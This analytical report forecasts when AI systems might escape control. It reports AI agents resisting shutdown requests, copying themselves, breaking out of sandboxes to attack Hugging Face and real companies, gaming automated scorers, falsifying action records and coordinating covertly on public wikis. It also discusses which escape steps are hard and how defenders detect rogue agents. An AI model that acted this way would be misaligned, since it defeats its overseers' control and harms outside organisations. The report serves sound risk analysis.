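| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check available | Stopped for a forged request |
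|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown requests when it had no way to check them, but practically none once it could. Much of the apparent resistance in tests without verification may therefore be caution about forgeries, which developers can reduce with fairly ordinary engineering. Some resistance remains even with verification, and on SWE-chat 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Qwen and Kimi were among the models that failed there, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 had no failures.

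Models mostly gave mundane reasons for not stopping, such as putting the task first or submitting nearly finished work. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A few failures are artefacts of the scoring. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures to which the researchers could assign a reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. On the two programming benchmarks, most models that failed to comply kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for explicit refusals would miss most of these cases.

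The tests behind Grok 4's 97% in 2025 and Grok 4.6's 0.4% are too different to show that xAI has fixed the problem. Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop and gave them no shutdown mechanism to tamper with, and they point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. Results for the same model also vary between experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked in their test, but it frequently moved another model's weights in the Berkeley team's work.

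Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The SWE-chat tests averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. This makes the SWE-chat results more believable than the benchmark results, although the judges' estimates do not establish what the tested models recognised.

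### An audit of the evidence

Most of these experiments use artificial settings, which raises the question of how strong their combined evidence is. Uuk and colleagues tried to answer that question for loss of control as a whole. Their audit, published in October 2026, covers models released up to mid-2025, so it includes none of the 2026 experiments. It also omits Palisade's experiments. They identified eight properties that appear in accounts of how AI systems could escape control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a system), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. They then graded 19 studies on three kinds of validity.

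- Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A model that resists shutdown because it misunderstood its instructions would be a poor measure of self-preservation.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. A test of open refusal, for example, misses quiet attempts to prevent a shutdown request.
- External validity is whether the result holds outside the test.

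Three of the researchers independently graded each study on each kind of validity as "reasonable", a reason for "caution", or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly "reasonable" grades made it "highly plausible" evidence that models have the property, and mostly "caution" grades made it "weakly plausible". For evidence against the property, the labels were "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible". If the evidence on a property mostly pointed one way, the researchers gave the property the best grade among its studies, and if the evidence conflicted, they called the property speculative.

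Six of the eight properties, including self-preservation, were rated weakly plausible. The evidence for self-preservation consisted of two studies, with "caution" grades on all three kinds of validity. One was Anthropic's blackmail experiment, extended to 16 models. Uuk and colleagues object that a model in this experiment could preserve its goal only through harmful action, so the experiment may have measured problem-solving instead. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because two studies disagreed, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. No study received a "reasonable" grade for external validity.

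The overall verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible". The scoring does not take into account how often a behaviour occurs, so the verdict is not a probability. If a model resisted shutdown in 95% of trials in a contrived experiment, the verdict would still be no better than "weakly plausible", while a rate of 1% in several realistic and well-designed tests could earn "highly plausible". The researchers also do not calculate how likely the eight properties are to occur together, because there is no established model of how they combine.

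The grades also depend on the graders' judgement. Stricter graders would rate self-preservation and five other properties as speculative, and only strategic deception as weakly plausible. More generous graders would raise agency and strategic deception to highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Better studies could raise the grades, but only up to a point, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system escapes would require letting one try. Responsible research may therefore never produce strong evidence for the most dangerous properties.

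### From a test rate to a date

These experiments give a date for only the first of the four events that forecasters confuse, resistance in a test. It had happened by May 2025, when Palisade said it knew of no earlier case of a model preventing its own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. Later disputes about motive affect what the event means, but not its date. The evidence is more consistent with models trying to finish a task than with models valuing their own survival.

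The rate from such a test measures a model's propensity to resist shutdown in a situation that researchers built. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent receives 10,000 stop requests a day and ignores 1% of them. It will ignore about 100 on the first day, but these need not lead to an escape, because the operator can still end the process from outside. To estimate the date of a first escape from this rate, a forecaster would also have to know how often agents work in environments they could escape from and whether they have the skills to do so, which other tests measure. When an escaped system could survive, and when loss of control would become irreversible, also depend on how hard people try to stop the system and how well prepared they are.

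Low failure rates don't rule out an early date either. Four models had no failures in 3,000 SWE-chat tests each, but even if the tests were independent, which they are not, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. Widely used agents may run millions of sessions.

Test scores can help to predict behaviour in other tests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* combined 29 evaluations into a single score for each of 13 models and compared it with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases, where failure meant achieving a harmful aim without a monitor noticing. The correlation was 0.84 (1 would be perfect), though it fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar capability, so a forecaster cannot predict a model's propensity to fail just by extending a capability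 trend. The simulated cases were also tests, and the researchers had no real losses of control to check the score against.

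## Tests of the skills needed to escape, and projections from them

An AI system that escaped from its operator's computers would need further skills to stay out of reach. It would have to obtain resources, mainly computing power and money to pay for it. It would also have to run copies of itself on the new machines and keep them running while people tried to remove them, all without human help for weeks or months. A brief escape may require none of these skills, but a system would probably need most of them to survive a serious attempt to stop it.

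Some researchers test these skills by asking models to copy themselves, or to carry out individual steps of the process, and recording where the models fail. Others measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, mostly in software. That length has grown steadily enough for forecasters to project it into the future.

### Two answers about replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a replication test called RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025). It splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The test has 86 tasks in 20 families, with easier and harder versions of the same skill. Black and colleagues tested five models and scored them on whether at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeded. The best model, Claude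 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions.

An agent with a 7% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Allowing ten attempts is sensible for an early warning, but in a real escape, an agent that had failed nine times would probably have alerted somebody.

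Bengio and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on the institute's tasks about obtaining computing power but less consistently on the others. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing companies use before opening an account. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models was yet a credible threat, but that models could gain the missing skills soon, or a human accomplice could supply them.

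Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai had already announced the opposite in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two open-weight models to copy themselves on the machine the models were using, and did not intervene. An attempt succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 9 of 10. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the system diagnosed a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model, which ended the attempt.

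The team then extended the experiment to 32 systems. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 of them could replicate themselves, including one whose model is small enough to run on a personal computer. Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

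The two tests disagree mainly because they cover different parts of the problem. In the Fudan experiments, the researchers supplied a suitable machine and put the model's files where the system could read them. The only obstacle was a login in the larger study. The system did not have to pay for anything or prove its identity, and nobody tried to remove the copy afterwards. The experiments therefore tested little more than RepliBench's installation step. The team chose open-weight models because an agent built on a closed model can copy its own program, but the copy would still depend on the developer's servers and would stop when the developer switched them off. To become independent, the agent would first have to obtain the weights, which developers guard.

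Pan and colleagues have a fair complaint about the companies' own tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only a few of the steps in replication, but they published little about the scaffolding, the program that lets a model plan and use tools, so a poor score may reflect poor scaffolding. The Fudan team used a version with more planning steps and tested the whole process from start to finish. Their results are good evidence that copying is no longer the hard part once a system has the files and a machine, but much weaker evidence that a system could get either for itself. The "red line" in the title therefore overstates the findings, and the "speculative" rating that Uuk and colleagues gave the evidence on replication seems fair.

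In its 2024 experiments, the Fudan team also arranged for a system to receive an order to copy itself when somebody shut it down, and the copy survived. Since the order came from the researchers, this shows that the system could copy itself, but not that it would do so without being told. In some runs of the 2025 study, a system working on another task learned of a planned shutdown and successfully copied itself without an explicit instruction.

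Later tests were harder. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses two settings modelled on commercial computing. In one, an agent manages an online service as demand changes, and it may legitimately start copies as long as it does not start too many. In the other, the agent faces termination and has to escape without making unnecessary copies. Success rates dropped sharply under the threat of termination, and many models scored 0%. The few that succeeded did worse on the measure of excess copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) introduced a similar scenario, in which an automated process keeps scaling down services to reclaim resources. In an earlier version of that test, agents could stay available just by enlarging the service they were already running.

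In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise*, which drew on 14 expert interviews, judged that AI systems had still not fully demonstrated the skills to escape and gather resources, but described the gap as "narrowing rapidly". All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are better read as a lower limit.

### The Safety Report's verdict and what came after

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The review also found a large gap between laboratory demonstrations of replication and the ability to persist in the real world.

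The replication scores were already dated, because they came from models released at least a year earlier and newer agents were improving quickly at long tasks. That same month, METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

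The claim that agents reliably fail at longer tasks is therefore out of date, at least for well-defined software work lasting a day or more. The claim about persistence has held up better because METR's results are barely relevant to it. An agent that is good at a 27-hour programming task may still be unable to keep itself running for a month while people try to remove it.

### How METR measures time horizons

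METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

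chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's software finds the values of h and k that best fit the agent's successes and failures.

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator also cannot lengthen a task by adding up small ones, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as a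 one-hour task.

The best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, reaching about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The estimates for individual models are rough. METR had few long tasks, and when METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note about the original paper's limitations published by METR (2026), a lead researcher on the paper said they had "no idea" whether the true figure for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

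The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to check this.

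Each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the usual assumption held fairly well. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may therefore have been easy, but this does not explain the fast growth since March 2025, when the best models had already passed half an hour.

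Mixing estimates from different sets of tasks can mislead. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra (2026) called the forecast for software "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November estimate was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's doubling time. However, the November tasks were harder and the February estimate was very uncertain, so the two numbers do not form a trend. They are still a reason to take the older doubling time seriously as an alternative.

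### Projecting the trend

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the number of months until it reaches some target is

t = d × log₂(target ÷ 27)

where t is now the waiting time, d is the doubling time in months, and the logarithm counts how many doublings separate 27 hours from the target. A working month is about 167 hours. Since 167 ÷ 27 is about 6.2, and it takes 2.6 doublings to multiply something by 6.2, the wait at the recent rate is 3.6 × 2.6, or about 9 months. The table repeats the calculation for a working year and for the older doubling time, counting from November 2026.

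| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About 9 months (late summer 2027) | About 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | About 22 months (autumn 2028) | About 43 months (mid-2030) |

The projected dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times higher or lower than 27 hours, every date shifts by 1.2 doublings, which is about 4 months at the faster rate and 8 at the slower one. The date for reaching a horizon of one working year differs by 21 months between the two rates.

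The rate may rise because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts much shorter timelines, partly because METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. The rate may also fall if companies run short of computing power or suitable training tasks.

It is also unclear what a horizon of a working year would mean. METR points out in its note on limitations that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months involve other people. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two, and the difference would be important for an escaped system.

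### Why a long time horizon is not an escape date

A 50% success rate is low for an escape, because a failed attempt may lead the operator to shut the agent down and tighten security, whereas a programmer can rerun an agent that fails at a coding task. The horizon at higher success rates is much shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that a model completes 27-hour tasks 50% of the time and 5.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR's curve would then predict a 99% success rate only for tasks of about 8 minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 27 hours would take another 7.7 doublings, or about 28 months at the recent rate.

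That last calculation is only a rough guide. METR considers 99% horizons impossible to measure without far more tasks, perhaps 300 very different ones at each length, and a curve fitted mostly to middle-range success rates provides little evidence about very high ones. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

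Unreliable agents could still escape if enough of them tried, because only one has to succeed. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of success, about ten would get out. But copies of a model tend to fail in the same places, as GPT-5 did on a third of the tasks near its horizon, so extra attempts would help less than this calculation suggests. Early failures would also warn the defenders, so reliability matters more if the attempts are spread over weeks than if many agents try at about the same moment.

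METR's tasks are also tidier than an escape would be, with clear instructions and automatic checks of the result. Models do worse when the work is messy or success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November study, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

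How much this lowers the estimates is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work followed the same trend, they would lag by about 18 months at the recent rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolations, which would lengthen the lag. Like an escape, work inside an AI company is full of unclear goals and unfamiliar systems, so it is a better model than a benchmark in that respect. But it often requires knowledge of the company's projects, which an escaping agent might not need.

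Neither benchmarks nor office work includes an opponent. During an escape, people would be changing passwords, blocking accounts and searching for copies. The defenses they had prepared beforehand would also improve from year to year, so the target in the formula would rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting escape today would require a 167-hour horizon and that defenders double this requirement every six months. The system's horizon grows by 1 ÷ 3.6 doublings a month and the requirement by 1 ÷ 6, so the gap closes by one doubling every 9 months. The system would need about 24 months to catch up, instead of 9 with a fixed requirement. If defenders doubled the requirement every 3.6 months, it would never catch up.

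Nobody has measured how fast the requirement rises. Defenders can use AI too, which might help them keep pace. But security varies widely between organisations, and an escaping agent would only need to find some that had fallen behind.

### One missing skill

The most basic objection to projecting an escape date from time horizons is that an escape requires several different steps, and a system that is weak at any one of them is unlikely to succeed, however good it is at the others. If there are five steps that must all succeed, and a system has a 90% chance at each of four and a 5% chance at the fifth, its overall chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. Perfecting the four strong skills would raise this only to 5%. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue, without giving numbers, that losing control of a system would require it to combine several abilities, in sequence and over a long period, in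 real environments.

AI skills are uneven enough for this to matter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including driving and using a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but on visual computer tasks they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting what was on the screen. If that gap still existed, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes on such tasks. Many everyday services, including some identity checks, are designed for a person who can use a screen and a camera.

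But a weak skill may only delay an escape. METR found that horizons in other domains were also growing exponentially. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a skill that was 40 to 100 times behind would reach today's software level in 19 to 24 months. Developers are working hard on computer use because customers want it, so that gap may close sooner.

A system might also avoid the step it cannot do. A person could help it, knowingly or not, and Black and colleagues warned that such help might fill the gaps in RepliBench. Or someone may already have given the system access it could not gain by itself. *Signals in the Noise* distinguishes an agent that breaks out and gathers resources from one that an institution legitimately installed and that exceeds its intended role. The installed agent needs only abilities that already exist.

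Avoiding one step can make another harder, though. An agent that cannot obtain its own weights could keep using a model through a company's service, but the company could then cut it off. An agent that runs a smaller open-weight model on scattered machines could not be cut off this way, but it would be less capable and so less likely to outwit the people looking for it. *Signals in the Noise* describes the few large providers that run the most capable models as the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent.

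The missing-skill objection is therefore strongest where people control the missing step. Better training may eventually teach a model to use a screen as well as a person does, but it will not by itself give the model a legal identity or a bank account. This step could stay difficult long after models have the software skills if cloud companies check who their customers are and keep improving those checks. If the companies drop the checks to accommodate legitimate AI agents, the step could become easy without any advance in AI.

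## Escapes and rogue agents observed up to late 2026

An AI agent working inside the company that developed it can skip some of the hardest steps in an escape, such as opening a cloud account or passing an identity check, because the company has already given it computers to use. In early 2026, METR assessed whether such agents could start a rogue deployment. By September, AI developers, a government institute and outside researchers had all described agents acting against real websites and organisations without permission.

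### METR's assessment of four AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the four weeks from February 16. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a related exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment undetected.

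METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, where means is close to capability and motive is close to propensity. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make a deployment highly robust, so strong security and monitoring could have ended it. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

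METR acknowledges that the exercise had limits. Any company could have left without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could redact non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant. But unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

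METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second report by early December. Its work that autumn was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Without a second assessment, the year's incidents are the best available evidence on whether rogue deployments are becoming more robust.

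### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate software from other systems and the internet. Some safeguards were off so that the test would show the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI, agents began reaching the internet on July 8 through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They found login details that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's own systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

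Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion first, largely with its own AI tools (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It cut off the agents on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19. The next day, 12 days after the agents had got out, it connected this activity to Hugging Face and took its first containment measures.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes on the same internal service since May, and some had used it to get online by May 26. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team said there was no need to stop it. Agents overloaded the service on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents got out through a different flaw the next day. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts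 the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and these dates support that reading.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found a way to generate the answers anyway, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this scorer. OpenAI had not included this check, so the answers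 would have passed.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions, apparently as small tests. METR may have missed more, because it relied on AI to read most of the transcripts and a small part of the activity was missing from its data. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or a further breach of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

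### Messages on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been meeting on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, they started posting links there on May 24. A human moderator noticed on June 2 and removed the posts as spam. The agents returned on June 16 and made about 13,000 edits in a week, saving backup copies of pages as the moderator deleted them. Activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI intervened, then resumed for a final burst on July 1 and 2.

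Hardly anyone else knew about this until September. Reuters reported that two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. The agents had shared test answers and ideas for getting around their restrictions. Volunteers began to find more sites within hours of the announcement, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters later put the number at ten or more, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008.

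*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about the activity for weeks. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and that it had disclosed the relevant incidents. It did not publicly explain how or why its agents had used other people's websites.

### Anthropic's review of old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of them, the earliest in April. In each of these runs, Claude's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a connection was open because Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment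 had misunderstood each other.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued even after recognising in its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic was encouraged that the newest model behaved best but cautioned that three cases are too few to establish a trend.

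The public registry's security system automatically removed the malicious package, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected an intrusion. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review began, and found all three incidents the next day. It also began discussing an independent review with METR.

Meta reported a similar incident in August, according to UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* METR (2026) found no evidence in an initial scan of its own evaluations that agents had hacked third parties.

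### The AI Security Institute's own incident

Between July 25 and 28, agents run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

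AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had lasted up to three days because AISI had no system for monitoring these tests as they ran. AISI's own investigation found no resulting harm, but in several cases only a watchful person had prevented it. AISI also planned a further review by METR.

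Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, so about a fifth of that model's 43 runs went wrong. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because the task was hard and some prompts wrongly implied that it had no legitimate solution. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

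Headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* have made "rogue" the usual word for these agents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait but obscures the important issues. The developers' accounts give this objection some support. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their tests. Out-Law points out that AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online. If the agents were only pursuing assigned tasks in badly secured environments, better security would be the obvious remedy.

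That explanation works best for Anthropic's incidents, in which the agents got out through an unsecured route after being told that nothing outside was real. It works less well for OpenAI's, because many of those agents had given up on their assigned tasks and were trying to fool the scorer, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The first attempt at better security also failed, and the agents escaped again a day after testing resumed. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

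Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get." Moody reports Cotra's personal judgement that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Import AI (2026) suggested that agent escapes may be becoming normal and raised the concern that agents able to communicate could develop misaligned goals together. Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but this is hard to reconcile with the wiki case, which OpenAI did not announce.

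Moody and Cotra disagree less than their language suggests. An incident can be a serious warning even if the software was only pursuing a test score, because a temporary task can be reason enough to break out. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, whatever their motive. The Hugging Face agents were not one, because OpenAI had started them and knew they were running, although nobody had authorised what they did.

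### Where the incidents fall among the four events

None of these incidents was mainly about resisting shutdown. They bear on the second event, a first escape.

| Incident | First known activity | First to notice | How long it lasted | Escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 8 | Hugging Face | 5 days until Hugging Face cut access, 12 until OpenAI began containment | Yes, through security flaws |
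| German wiki | May 24 | A volunteer moderator | About 4 weeks, with a brief return in July | Yes, by a route OpenAI has not explained |
| Anthropic | April | Anthropic, in a later review | Undetected for up to 3 months | Yes, through a connection left open by mistake |
| AISI | July 25 | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | No, internet access was allowed |

The first known escape therefore dates from April 2026, or from May if only breaking through a barrier counts as an escape. Another case from April was not an unsanctioned escape, because testers had told Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of its sandbox. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that it succeeded and then, without permission, published details of what it had done.

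None of these systems survived a determined effort to stop it. OpenAI's agents acted on outside systems while running on OpenAI's machines, so the company could have stopped them by ending the test. Anthropic reported that Claude never copied itself out. The wiki agents kept posting despite the moderator's deletions, but the moderator was one volunteer with no control over the agents, so this is weak evidence that they could survive a serious attempt to stop them. The incidents are consistent with METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. They don't show how well a system could keep itself running if it tried, because these agents were trying to pass tests. Many agents' runs ended around the start of July 12, including those of all the central coordinators METR identified in the attack, and METR could not determine why.

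### What a more serious sign would look like

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, proposes a warning scale for such incidents. The scale has levels from 0 to 5 and uses an approach borrowed from intelligence agencies. It tracks seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

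- Level 0: no indicators observed anywhere.
- Level 1: indicators seen only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in real-world use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator.
- Level 3: consistent patterns across several real-world incidents, or two or more indicators in the same system.
- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
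- Level 5: control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm occurs at scale.

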